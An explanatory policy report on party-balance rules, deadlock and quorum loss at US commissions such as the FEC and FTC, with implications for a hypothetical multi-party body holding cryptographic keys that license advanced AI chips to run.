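# Party-Balance Rules and Deadlock in Bipartisan Commissions, and What They Imply for Bodies Holding the Keys to AI Compute

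## What party-balance rules are, and what an AI keyholder body would be

Many public bodies make decisions by a vote of several members rather than through a single head. A partisan-balance requirement is a legal rule on how the seats of such a body are divided between political parties. The US Congress wrote one of the earliest in 1882, when it created a five-member commission to keep polygamists from voting or running for office in Utah and allowed no more than three members to belong to one party. *Partisan Balance with Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) reports that Congress has set up at least forty more bodies with such a rule over the past century.

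A keyholder body is a newer idea that no government has put into practice. Its members would jointly hold the cryptographic keys that let the most advanced AI chips run, and the chips would stop unless enough members kept approving their use. Its designers would have to decide who sits on it and how they vote, and commissions with party seats offer a long record of what happens when rivals have to share power.

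### Three kinds of balance rule

A party cap limits how many members of a body may belong to the same party, usually to a bare majority. Most federal balance rules take this form. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law against discrimination at work, has five members, and no more than three may come from the same party. A cap does not guarantee the other party any seats. Feinstein and Hemel point out that a Republican president could lawfully fill the commission with three Republicans and two independents. A president could also comply by appointing three allies and leaving the other two seats vacant, so that the commission had no opposition members. Nine federal boards with a balance rule had no opposition members in April 2026, according to *Dismantling Independence*, a survey by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal government.

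Under an even split, no party may hold more than half the seats. The International Trade Commission, which judges whether imports injure American industries, has six seats and a limit of three per party. The president must also choose its chair from a different party than the last one, as Datla and Revesz (2013) note in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies*. The Federal Election Commission, which polices campaign money, has the same six-seat split. Only a handful of federal bodies follow this pattern. Other party caps normally give one party a majority when every seat is filled, but under an even split neither party has one, so a decision needs at least one vote from the other side.

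The remaining kind of rule gives rival parties a say in appointments. For some of their most senior judicial posts, Spain and Germany require a parliamentary majority so large that one party can seldom reach it alone. Another way is to divide the power to choose members, as with the US Commission on Civil Rights, an advisory body that cannot issue binding rules. The president picks four of its eight members, and the leaders of both parties in Congress recommend the other four.

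That commission also has an even split, and its history shows the risk of relying on party labels. In 2003 and 2004, two of its Republican members re-registered as independents, and President George W. Bush then appointed two more Republicans. Six of the eight members were now Republicans or had been until shortly before. The Justice Department's lawyers considered this legal because, in their reading, only the other members' party registration on the day a new member joined mattered.

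### Capture, deadlock, quorum and the default outcome

The Civil Rights Commission episode is an example of capture, by which critics of a commission usually mean control of its decisions by one party, or by one leader through that party's members. Balance rules exist to prevent capture, but they can cause deadlock, a vote in which no option gets the number of votes the law requires. Six commissioners who need four votes to act are deadlocked when they split three to three. A body with an odd number of seats can also deadlock when a vacancy leaves two members on each side.

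A quorum is the smallest number of members who must be in office or present for the body to act. Datla and Revesz give an example of how it interacts with a balance rule. A five-member agency has four members in office and needs three for a quorum. The fourth member's term ends, and the successor must be a cross-party appointee, meaning someone from a different party than the appointing president. The president has little reason to nominate anyone, since the three remaining members can still act and may all be allies. Senators may also prefer to hold out for a nominee they like better. Datla and Revesz cite studies of the Federal Communications Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board that found vacancies lasted longer when the seat had to go to the other party. Some statutes reduce the problem by letting a member stay on as a holdover after the term ends until a successor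 arrives. Without such a provision, the seat becomes vacant, and one more departure would leave the agency in the example unable to act.

Removal at will, meaning dismissal without a legally recognised reason, can produce the same result much faster. In 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, and of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between private employers and their workers. He did so although the law protected members of both boards against removal at will. Both boards went without a quorum for several months and could not decide cases.

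The default outcome is what happens when a body reaches no decision. For a federal employee appealing a dismissal, the default was that the dismissal stood while the appeal waited. The Partnership for Public Service points out that the administration was making large-scale changes to the federal workforce in those same months. The missing quorum therefore favoured the government as an employer, whether or not anyone had planned it.

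The default outcome of a tied vote depends on the body's job. A tie means no penalty if the body punishes wrongdoing, and no permit if it grants permission. The same three-to-three vote can therefore help an industry before one commission and hurt it before another, and a party that expects to like the default doesn't need to win the vote.

### Why legislatures adopt these rules, and how common they are

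Feinstein and Hemel found little debate in Congress about the first party-balance rules and consider the original reason for them obscure. They note that the rules appeared in the 1880s, during a national campaign against giving government jobs to the winning party's supporters. In President Woodrow Wilson's first term (1913–1917), Congress applied the rules to five major agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission. Senators said at the time that the rules would make agencies less partisan and more expert, but did not explain how.

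One explanation scholars have since offered is that minority members alert Congress when the majority strays from what legislators wanted. Another is that members from a different party may restrain group polarisation, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for the tendency of people who already agree to push each other towards more extreme positions. Datla and Revesz add a more political motive, which is that a balance rule makes it harder for a president to take over an agency by replacing members as they leave. The political scientist David Lewis found that Congress uses such rules more often when different parties control Congress and the White House. That pattern suggests that distrust between the branches has mattered a good deal, whatever senators said about expertise.

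The main objection comes from lawyers who think the president should control the whole executive branch. Ronald Krotoszynski and colleagues complained in 2015 that balance rules make presidents depend on "political enemies" to do their job. Feinstein and Hemel answer that the rules also help an incoming president. The other party has only a bare majority on the commission, so the new president needs fewer departures to gain control than if the predecessor had filled every seat with allies. They note that their research measured who gets appointed, not how well the agencies worked, so it did not test the larger claim that mixed agencies make better decisions.

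The rules are common. Feinstein and Hemel write that more than half of all multi-member federal agencies have one, citing Datla and Revesz, who write "about half" in their text but list balance rules at 27 of 43 agencies. The Partnership for Public Service looked only at full-time boards and commissions and found a rule at 23 of 33. Presidents also comply, at least with the wording. Feinstein and Hemel found no case of a president exceeding a party limit, or of anyone asking a court to strike down a decision because an agency had too many members from one party.

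### How a chip licence would work

Training and running the most capable AI models takes large numbers of specialised processors. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for governing AI through these chips: big installations are hard to hide, sellers can turn customers away, and regulators can count units of computation. Export controls already restrict who may buy the chips. A licence to run would go further by determining whether a chip works after the sale.

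*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes that the manufacturer spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block would do a simple job that the chip cannot work without, such as adding numbers or routing data. Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a percent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Each block keeps a counter, called its usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives, and falls by one with each operation the block allows. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip can no longer compute properly.

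Getting a licence takes a short exchange:

1. The block generates a long random number, which cryptographers call a nonce.
2. The chip passes the number out, probably through its owner, to whoever has the authority to approve its use.
3. That authoriser signs the number with a private key and sends the signature back. This signature is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit, and raises its allowance if the signature is good.

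The scheme depends on public-key cryptography, in which anyone with the public key can check a signature but only the holder of the private key can make one. The private key therefore never has to be on the chip. Each licence is tied to one random number, so an owner cannot reuse an old licence.

The authoriser never sends an "off" command because, Petrie argues, nobody can be sure of reaching a chip in an unknown location with no internet connection. Such a chip has to stop by itself when approval stops coming, an arrangement known as a deadman's switch. Petrie's calculations assume one or two licences a day for each block, and Petrie suggests letting each licence last for days so that a broken connection does not halt legitimate work.

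A committee could control the private key. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys, so that none can issue licences alone. The simplest version is a threshold rule, under which any *k* of *n* keyholders can authorise an action, such as any three of five. Petrie also recommends keeping backups in several places, because the chips would stop working permanently if the authoriser lost every copy of the keys.

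Petrie treats the choice of authorising parties as outside the paper's scope and mentions only two options in a footnote, domestic regulators and the countries in an international agreement. A domestic regulator could be set up as a keyholder body with seats for political parties, but that would be an extension of Petrie's design.

Even the engineering is at an early stage. Ansari grades twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale of readiness. Joint cryptographic control of training runs, which Ansari compares to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, gets the lowest grade, "speculative", because no prototype exists. Licensing by a single authority gets a higher grade. It still needs research and development, but engineers could build early versions on security features already in commercial chips. Ansari's open questions about joint control include how to select the signatories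 and what to do when one of them does not respond. These correspond to appointments and vacancies in a commission.

Legislation in the United States falls well short of this. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering in November 2026 for the annual defence bill, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to stop smuggling to China, but it would not make chips need a licence to run. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the tracking requirements were "potentially infeasible", although Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

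### When the keyholders disagree

Because licences expire, a deadlock among keyholders that lasted longer than the current licences would stop chips that are already running, along with whatever depends on them. Vacancies would have the same effect if they left too few keyholders to sign. By contrast, when a commission that grants permits splits evenly, the applicant only fails to get something new.

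Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, work through this problem for a related design, in which chips enforce rules that major states must periodically re-sign. In their basic version, every state must sign any change to the rules, and each set of rules expires after a period such as three months. If the states cannot agree on the next set, every chip locks down. Aarne and Petrie worry that a single state could use the threat of a lockdown to extract excessive concessions, so they would let a majority temporarily extend the existing rules.

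If one signature were enough to extend the old rules, a state could publicly agree to stricter ones and quietly keep extending the old ones for its own data centres, but if an extension took many signatures, a small group could again hold out for concessions. Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the veto, on the argument that AI development with consequences for everyone should continue only while all the major parties consent. For operating licences, they mention the opposite arrangement, in which any one state's signature keeps a chip running and only a unanimous refusal can stop it.

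If the same members have the same disagreement, the chips stop running under a unanimity rule but keep running where one signature is enough. Someone who wants AI development to slow down can therefore win under unanimity by refusing to sign or by leaving a seat unfilled, while someone who wants it to continue can win under the one-signature rule. Commissions with party seats have faced this choice for more than a century, with lower stakes and no cryptography. The question for each is who gains from the default outcome when members disagree or seats are empty.

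## The US Federal Election Commission: tied votes and a lost quorum

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the civil law on money in US federal elections. It needs four votes out of six to investigate anyone, settle a case or sue, so a tie benefits a campaign that has broken the rules. Since spring 2025, empty seats have had the same effect, because too few commissioners remain to reach four votes.

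### Six seats and four votes

Congress created the FEC in 1974, after controversy over fundraising in the presidential campaigns of the 1960s and then the Watergate scandal. A party that controlled an agency able to investigate candidates could use it against its opponents. In *Dysfunction and Deadlock*, Ravel (2017) writes that Congress meant to stop a single party from having undue influence over the agency or its cases. Ravel, a Democratic commissioner at the time, thought the agency was failing, but Republicans who have served on it describe its purpose in much the same way.

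The first version of the law gave the president two of the six appointments and the leaders of the House and the Senate two each. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1976, in *Buckley v. Valeo*, because the Constitution does not let Congress appoint officers with such powers. Since then, presidents have nominated all six commissioners, subject to a Senate vote. Congressional leaders still seem to suggest names, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2025). In 2005, for example, the Senate Democratic leader Harry Reid said he was pleased that the president had acted on his two recommendations.

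No party may hold more than three seats, and the commission has usually had three Democrats and three Republicans. Steven Walther, one of Reid's choices, called himself an independent but often voted with the Democrats. Commissioners serve a single six-year term, and two terms end every two years. The president has no duty to name successors on time, and commissioners whose terms have ended can stay on with full powers until they are replaced.

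An even split can cause deadlock because investigations, lawsuits, audits and new regulations all require four votes. So do advisory opinions, which are the commission's formal answers to campaigns that ask whether a plan would be legal. The requirement stays at four when seats are empty, so a commission with only four members must be unanimous to take any of these actions.

### A complaint that ended three to three

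Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that a group called Freedom Vote had spent heavily on politics without registering as a political committee. Registered committees must tell the public how they raise and spend their money.

Anyone can file such a complaint by swearing to it before a notary. The agency's lawyers send a copy to the accused, read the reply and recommend a course of action to the commissioners. The FEC told a House committee in its *Responses to Questions from the Minority Members* (2025) that, by March 2025, the lawyers' office had gone more than eleven years with only an acting head.

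The commissioners then vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. The standard is low, because a yes vote only allows an investigation. In the Freedom Vote case, the commissioners voted yes unanimously. In a court filing, CREW (2023) quotes three of them, Walther and the Democrats Shana Broussard and Ellen Weintraub, as writing that the investigation "obtained overwhelming evidence" that the group was an unregistered political committee by 2014.

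The commission next voted on whether there was probable cause, which it must find before it can take a violator to court. The commissioners split three to three on 9 November 2021, and without a fourth vote the commission could not go on to conciliation, its term for negotiating a settlement. A motion to drop the case under prosecutorial discretion, an agency's freedom to spend its resources on other cases, also failed. Although the commission never formally decided against enforcement, the result for Freedom Vote was the same as if it had won.

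The three commissioners who wanted to continue judged the evidence "overwhelming". No commissioner had voted against investigating the complaint, and the tie came only after the staff had investigated it.

Other complaints stop at the first vote, on whether to investigate. In 2012 a complaint alleged that Murray Energy, a coal company, and its chief executive had pressed employees to donate to Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, including by threatening to fire them. Ravel reports that the agency's lawyers recommended an investigation and three commissioners blocked it. Five other complaints alleged that donors had hidden their names by sending millions of dollars to political groups through shell companies. Over four years, commissioners made more than ten motions to investigate, and none passed.

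A tie can also narrow a case without ending it. The FEC's lawyers recommended a full investigation of the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, a nonprofit that bought political advertisements. The commissioners deadlocked on some recommendations but agreed on a limited investigation. The investigation found that 85% of the group's 2010 spending, or $4.77 million, went to such advertisements. Three commissioners then refused to find a violation or negotiate a settlement.

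Ties affect more than the parties to a case. Garrett notes that campaign lawyers disagree about what a tie means. Some see it as a chance to test the limits of the law, since the commission found no violation, while others think it leaves the question open. Ravel quotes a *New York Times* report that Republican commissioners had in effect loosened the rules just by signalling what they were willing to enforce.

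### How often the commissioners split

The commission's critics and defenders both have figures for how often this happens, and much of their disagreement comes from what they count.

Ravel's office reviewed the recorded votes in every enforcement case that the commission closed from 2006 to 2016. These were the more complicated cases, since late or missing reports usually go to a separate programme with preset fines. The office treated all votes as substantive except those to close a file. Ravel defines a deadlock as any vote with fewer than four in favour, such as a three-to-three split.

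By this method, commissioners deadlocked on 2.9% of substantive votes in cases closed in 2006 and on 30% in cases closed in 2016. Most of the increase came in 2013, when the rate jumped to 26.2% from an average of 9.6% up to 2012. The share of cases with at least one deadlocked vote rose from 4.2% to 37.5%, and the share that closed because of a deadlock rose from zero to 12.5%.

Other counts from those years also show deadlocks becoming more common. The Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission* (2009) found a substantive deadlock in 13% of the cases closed in the year to June 2009, and the Service's later count for 2014 was 24.4%. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, found that commissioners deadlocked on 0.9% of 1,036 enforcement votes in 2003 and 22.5% of 204 in 2013.

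Ravel also points to fines, which fell from more than $5.5 million in 2006 to $595,425 in 2016. That comparison is weaker because a single record penalty of $3.8 million, against the mortgage company Freddie Mac, made up most of the 2006 total.

For a newer count requested by a House committee, Commission staff looked at 451 cases that commissioners had discussed in closed meetings after April 2019 and that were over by May 2023. In 289 cases, or 64%, there was at least one split vote, meaning that no position had four supporters. In 64 cases, or 14%, every vote was split except the one to close the file. Three Republican commissioners reported these numbers to the committee and disputed what they meant (Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, in *Supplemental Responses*).

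They made two objections. First, commissioners often propose a motion they expect to lose, to record their first preference or to test support, and then agree on something else. In one case against a congressional campaign, a motion to dismiss failed by one vote to five. The commissioners then voted unanimously at every stage, and the campaign admitted violations and paid a substantial penalty. Second, the count left out 168 cases that the commission had settled with a single vote outside its meetings. Adding those lowers the 64% to 46.7% and the 14% to 10.3%.

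| Who reported the figure | Cases covered | What was measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | Closed July 2008 to June 2009 | At least one deadlock | 13% |
| Ravel | Closed in 2006 | At least one deadlock | 4.2% |
| Ravel | Closed in 2016 | At least one deadlock | 37.5% |
| Ravel | Closed in 2016 | Closed because of a deadlock | 12.5% |
| Cooksey and colleagues | April 2019 to May 2023, with the 168 extra cases | At least one split vote | 46.7% |
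| Cooksey and colleagues | April 2019 to May 2023, with the 168 extra cases | Every vote split, except to close the file | 10.3% |

Sean Cooksey, one of the three, told the House committee in September 2023 that commissioners had reached "some kind of bipartisan agreement" in 90% of the 500 cases completed since January 2021, according to Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023). This is consistent with the other figures, since it leaves about one case in ten in which commissioners agreed on nothing. A case like Freedom Vote could count as agreement, because the commissioners voted unanimously to investigate before the tie that ended it.

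An earlier Republican count showed more agreement. In 2016 the three Republican commissioners told NBC News that 86% of that year's votes had a bipartisan majority and 78% were unanimous. Ravel replied that the 394 votes included 20 approvals of minutes, dozens of staffing decisions and more than 50 routine fines for late reports.

Both parties' figures for cases that ended only in ties are therefore close, at about 10% to 14%, but the parties disagree about which cases those are. Ravel writes that in nearly every major case of the preceding years, commissioners had deadlocked on investigating or had failed to hold violators fully accountable. The report supports this with 18 complaints that Ravel's office picked as illustrations, so they can't establish how often major cases fail. The counts in the table don't weight cases by the money involved or by importance.

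### Whether deadlock is a fault or the purpose

Some Republican commissioners have defended the ties. Lee Goodman told the *New York Times* while serving on the commission that "Congress set this place up to gridlock" and that the agency was working as Congress intended.

Bradley Smith, a former Republican chairman of the FEC, has made this case at length. In 2005 he founded the Center for Competitive Politics, which opposes many limits on political spending. Its *Delusions about "Dysfunction"* (2015) calls the FEC's disputes minor compared with scandals at the tax authority and other federal agencies, and treats the calls for reform as an attempt to bring in new rules on political speech. Smith had already answered the charge of weak enforcement while he was a commissioner, in *A Toothless Anaconda* (Smith and Hoersting, 2002), whose subtitle includes "overenforcement" alongside "impotence".

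The argument rests on what the FEC regulates. Cooksey (2023), in *Written Testimony of Sean J. Cooksey*, told the House committee that the FEC is the only agency whose sole purpose is to regulate political speech, an activity at the core of what the Constitution protects. If an investigation itself burdens speech, it does harm even when the accused is cleared. Someone who holds this view would rather let some violators go than let one party investigate the other. The Republican commissioner Trey Trainor told the same hearing that the agency had already become "weaponized", and cited an investigation into a pro-Trump Facebook page that the agency later dropped.

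Critics answer that the commission has a law to enforce and that three of its members would not enforce it. Donald McGahn, then a Republican commissioner and later President Trump's White House counsel, said he would "plead guilty as charged" to not enforcing the law as Congress had passed it, but that he meant to enforce it as the courts had upheld it. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, argues that the deadlocks hurt people trying to follow the rules and help those who would rather ignore them.

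That criticism has some force even for people who care mainly about speech. A campaign that asks for an advisory opinion and gets a tied vote does not learn whether its plan is legal. It may drop the plan out of caution, or go ahead and expect another tie if someone complains.

The effect of the four-vote requirement depends on why commissioners vote as they do. The 1974 design guards against members who protect their own party and pursue the other. If that were the main problem, the requirement would stop biased prosecutions and still let through the cases that both parties considered serious. Ravel instead describes a bloc that objects to much of campaign finance law, whoever is accused. An NBC News analysis of votes on whether to investigate, in cases closed since 2015, found that the Republicans voted together 98% of the time and the other three commissioners 87% of the time. If one side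 doubts the law itself, ties put its view into effect in every contested case, without a majority in Congress to change the statute.

The rules can't explain the change, because the commission had the same six seats and four-vote requirement in 2003, when commissioners deadlocked on fewer than one enforcement vote in a hundred. Trevor Potter, a Republican commissioner from 1991 to 1995, recalls a Democratic colleague promising to vote with him on a complaint against a Democratic member of Congress. Potter writes that he would have thought himself a failure if he had spared his own party and voted to punish the other. Partisan sort, the growing match between a person's party and their ideology, probably accounts for some of the difference, because it leaves fewer members with a reason to vote with the other party.

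Critics complained about the agency before it began to deadlock. The election lawyer Bob Bauer reminded a Senate committee that they called it "stalled from the start" in the 1970s, when the charge was that Congress had filled it with weak commissioners who did what legislators wanted. Bauer lists remedies that reformers have proposed since, including a stronger chair, an additional commissioner and a power for the general counsel to break ties. Each would give someone the deciding vote, and whoever appointed that person could then control enforcement against both parties. Congress chose an even number of commissioners because of that danger.

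### How courts treat a tie

Complainants can go to court to challenge the commission's dismissal of a complaint or its failure to act on one within 120 days. If a judge finds the dismissal or inaction contrary to law, the commission has 30 days to comply with the ruling. If it doesn't, the complainant may sue the accused directly.

When the commissioners tie, the commission as a whole gives no reasons for judges to review. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington held that commissioners who cause a dismissal by voting against the advice of the commission's lawyers must explain their votes. In 1992 it held that their reasons count as the agency's, because their votes controlled the outcome. Judges then deferred to those reasons as they would to a majority's, so three commissioners could have their reading of the law prevail in court even though they were too few to adopt it as a regulation.

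The Supreme Court weakened that advantage in 2024, when it ended the general practice of deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes. By then the commissioners who voted no had a second protection, because courts seldom review an agency's choice to save its resources for other cases. In 2018 the appeals court ruled that it could not review the dismissal of the case against the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, because the three commissioners who blocked it had invoked prosecutorial discretion. In 2021 it applied the same rule to an explanation that consisted mostly of legal argument and mentioned discretion only briefly. After that, three commissioners could keep a case out of court by adding a sentence about discretion to their reasons.

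Commissioners on the other side found a way round this. Closing a file also takes four votes, so if three commissioners withhold theirs after a tie, the case stays formally open. The votes and the reasons remain confidential, and there is no dismissal for a court to uphold. After the 120 days, the complainant can sue over the inaction. The commission needs four votes to defend itself, so three members can also keep it from appearing in court, and it then loses by default.

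In one such case, Giffords, a gun-safety organisation founded by the former congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, sued the FEC in 2019 for failing to act on complaints about the National Rifle Association's (NRA) campaign spending. It won, and the judgment allowed it to sue NRA affiliates itself. Several years later the NRA tried to overturn that judgment, and its supporters called the practice of leaving files open a "weaponization" of the commission.

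In a brief supporting Giffords, CREW (2026) argues that the abuse lies instead with commissioners who block a case and then withhold their reasons, because complainants need those reasons to get a court to review the decision. It adds that the accused can choose to lift the secrecy of an open case. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion* (2026), the appeals court ruled against the NRA on 4 September 2026 because the NRA had not been a party to the suit and had no standing to appeal. The ruling therefore did not settle whether commissioners may use open files in this way.

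The same court had already narrowed the route in 2024. In a case about a political group called 45Committee, it held that the commission complies with an order to act once it votes, even if the vote is a tie.

The four-vote requirement let one bloc stop enforcement from starting and the other stop it from officially ending. The second veto led to no enforcement by the commission. It left the decision to private groups with the money to sue, so the complaints most likely to go forward were those that mattered to a well-funded organisation.

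Lawsuits over ordinary dismissals also continue. CREW is suing on behalf of two Georgia voters who complained that several organisations had passed along $5 million to hide its source during the state's 2020 Senate elections. FEC staff recommended an investigation, but the commissioners split along party lines and the commission dismissed the complaint. On 30 September 2026 a court refused to throw out the claim that the FEC had used the wrong standard for "reason to believe".

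### The quorum losses of 2008 and 2019–20

The FEC has dropped below four commissioners, and so lost its quorum, four times.

The first loss of a quorum lasted for the first six months of 2008. Several commissioners held temporary appointments made while the Senate was away. Those ran out before the Senate had confirmed replacements, leaving only David Mason, a Republican, and Weintraub. The commissioners had anticipated this, and in December 2007 they added a section to their rules, known as Directive 10, that let a smaller group carry on with budgets, contracts and other administrative work. Under that section, no motion could pass on the votes of one party's members alone.

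Mason and Weintraub also met in public to discuss requests for advisory opinions, although they could not vote on them. Some campaign lawyers objected that the two had no authority to give guidance. McGahn, then a lawyer for a senator's campaign, withdrew a request the campaign had made. Later that year the Senate confirmed new members, including McGahn, and the commission returned to work with a backlog.

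The quorum losses of 2019 and 2020 followed long-unfilled vacancies. Ravel resigned in February 2017 and Goodman a year later, and nobody replaced them. That left four commissioners, the minimum for a quorum, so the commission lost its quorum when the Republican Matthew Petersen resigned at the end of August 2019. Trump had nominated Trainor for Petersen's seat two years earlier, but the Senate confirmed him only in May 2020, by 49 votes to 43. Trainor took office on 5 June, restoring the quorum, but another Republican, Caroline Hunter, resigned four weeks later, and the commission lacked a quorum again until December.

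By April 2020, about 300 cases were waiting for a quorum, and around three dozen of them concerned alleged foreign interference in elections, according to *Not an April's Fools Joke* by Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform. Issue One counted 68 cases at risk of passing the five-year limit, after which the FEC can no longer seek civil penalties.

### No quorum since spring 2025

In January 2025 the commission had all six members. Cooksey resigned on 20 January to become counsel to Vice President JD Vance. On 31 January Trump sent Weintraub, then the chair, a letter dismissing her. She had been a holdover since her term ended in 2007. Weintraub described the letter as "purporting to remove me", and a group of Democratic senators called the dismissal illegal. Campaign finance law does not set out when a president may dismiss a commissioner. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on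 a president's power to remove members of independent agencies in a case about the Federal Trade Commission.

The Republican Allen Dickerson left on 30 April 2025, the day his term ended, although he could have stayed as a holdover. His departure left three commissioners and no quorum. Trainor left on 3 October to run for Congress in Texas. If Trump had not dismissed Weintraub, the commission would have had four members and could have kept voting for another five months, until Trainor left. The other three departures were resignations by Republicans, which holdover status could not prevent.

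The two who remain, Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, are both Democrats. According to the FEC Office of the Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the FEC for FY 2026* (2025), the commission had never before had members from only one party. This triggered the condition in Directive 10 for the first time. Broussard and Lindenbaum can agree on a contract or a budget estimate, but their agreement doesn't count because both votes come from the same party. The rule that the commissioners wrote to prevent capture during a quorum loss has therefore blocked even the administrative work that Directive 10 was meant to keep going. The inspector general also reported that 52 staff had left or were about to leave between October 2024 and the end of 2025, nearly double the usual number for a year, though this period was slightly longer.

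Staff still collect and publish campaign reports, answer questions and accept complaints. According to Broussard's *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026), the commission can no longer resolve enforcement cases, make rules or issue advisory opinions, among other things. The Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, but it answers to the president and has no party-balance rule, so one party controls the only federal enforcement left.

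The commission can't defend most new lawsuits either. Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic fundraising group, complained in August 2025 that the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) had paid for candidates' television advertisements from accounts reserved for other purposes. In February 2026 the PAC sued the FEC for failing to act. The FEC told the court in its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) that four members would have to authorise a defence and that it had only two. In another suit over inaction, a court entered a default against the commission in June 2026 (FEC, 2026).

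Like the files that commissioners left open on purpose, these cases could lead to private suits. The NRSC (2026) has asked the court to dismiss the Senate Majority PAC case on the ground that an agency without a quorum does not break the law by failing to act. If judges accept this argument, the lack of a quorum would protect the accused from private suits as well as from the FEC. If they reject it, a party could bypass the commission by waiting until it loses its quorum and then suing opponents directly.

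The number of unresolved enforcement cases doubled in a year, from 154 to 307, CBS News reported in October 2026. Public Citizen called 307 a record, though Issue One had counted roughly 300 in 2020. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that about a third of the cases were close to the five-year limit by December. Delay will soon have the same effect on those cases as a dismissal, but without a vote or written reasons for a court to review.

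The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 took place without a working commission. CBS News' *The nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) noted that forecasters expected the most expensive election cycle on record. It also reported that a Republican and a Democratic House member had asked the FEC in July for help with a concern about artificial intelligence, when the commission could not make rules. A restored commission could still penalise violations from 2026, since the five-year time limit has only begun to run, but any penalty will come after the winners have taken office.

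Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, nearly ten months after the FEC lost its quorum. The Republican-controlled Senate did not act on them before the election, in which Democrats won control of both chambers from January. Days after the election, ten former Republican commissioners urged the Senate leader to act quickly. Greenwood (2026), in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*, reports their warning that the nominations could otherwise stall "indefinitely". They wrote that Republicans had long defended the FEC's structure because it keeps either party from controlling enforcement, but that this requires a bipartisan quorum. The signers included Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, whose resignations had emptied three of the seats.

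*Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved the nominees on a party-line vote on 1 December. The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December, in a package of more than 100 nominations. Confirmation looked likely enough that Issue One published a statement headed "Back in Business" before the vote.

With Stow and Woodson the commission would have two members from each party and would need all four votes to act. Any one commissioner could block a case, whereas blocking one on a full commission takes three. Another resignation would end the quorum again. A keyholder body that always required four signatures would have the same weakness, and its members would have only days to replace a missing colleague before the licences expired.

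## The Federal Trade Commission and the privacy board: party caps when a president can remove members

Unlike the FEC's four-vote requirement, a party cap alone does not keep one party from running a commission. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, and the Republican members continued to run the agency.

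### A maximum without a minimum

The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 provides for five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same political party. Like other party caps, this one sets no minimum for any party. The Act also sets no deadline for filling a vacancy, and it lets the remaining commissioners exercise all the agency's powers.

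Vacancies alone have produced a one-party FTC. After two Republicans resigned, the agency had three Democrats and no Republicans for about a year from spring 2023. President Joe Biden had broken no rule, and the commissioners kept bringing cases, including one that accused Amazon of enrolling customers in Prime without their consent. The Senate confirmed two Republicans in March 2024.

A separate clause did more than the cap to keep minority members in place. It let a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Under this rule, known as for-cause protection, a Republican president could expect a confirmed Democrat to serve until the term ended. Trump had nominated one of the Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter, in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously.

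### The dismissals of March 2025

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named one of the Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, as chair. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as former chairs usually do. That left two Democrats and two Republicans while Trump's nominee for Khan's seat waited for a Senate vote.

In March Trump dismissed Slaughter and the other Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he gave none of the reasons for removal listed in the statute. He told them that keeping them would be "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities" and that the Constitution gave him the power to remove them.

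Republicans would have had a three-to-two majority without the dismissals, because the Senate confirmed Trump's nominee, Mark Meador, in April. The dismissals ended the short period in which a tie was possible. They also left no Democrat on the commission to write a dissent or to warn Congress about what the majority was doing.

Unlike the FEC, the FTC kept working. In September 2025 a court entered a $2.5 billion judgment in the Amazon case, which three Democratic commissioners had started and three Republicans ended. One of those Republicans, Melissa Holyoak, later left, and the FTC had only two members when the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026. It also had two members in 2017 and 2018, but they were from different parties, so either could block the other.

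Slaughter and Bedoya sued. Bedoya then resigned, and the district court dismissed his claims as moot but ordered the government to let Slaughter return. In September 2025 an appeals court refused to suspend that order, because the Supreme Court had decided the same question about the same agency ninety years earlier. The Supreme Court then suspended the order and took the case.

### Humphrey's Executor

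The earlier case also began when a president wanted a friendlier FTC. William Humphrey, a conservative Republican commissioner, had called the agency "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal and asked him to resign. Humphrey refused, so Roosevelt fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

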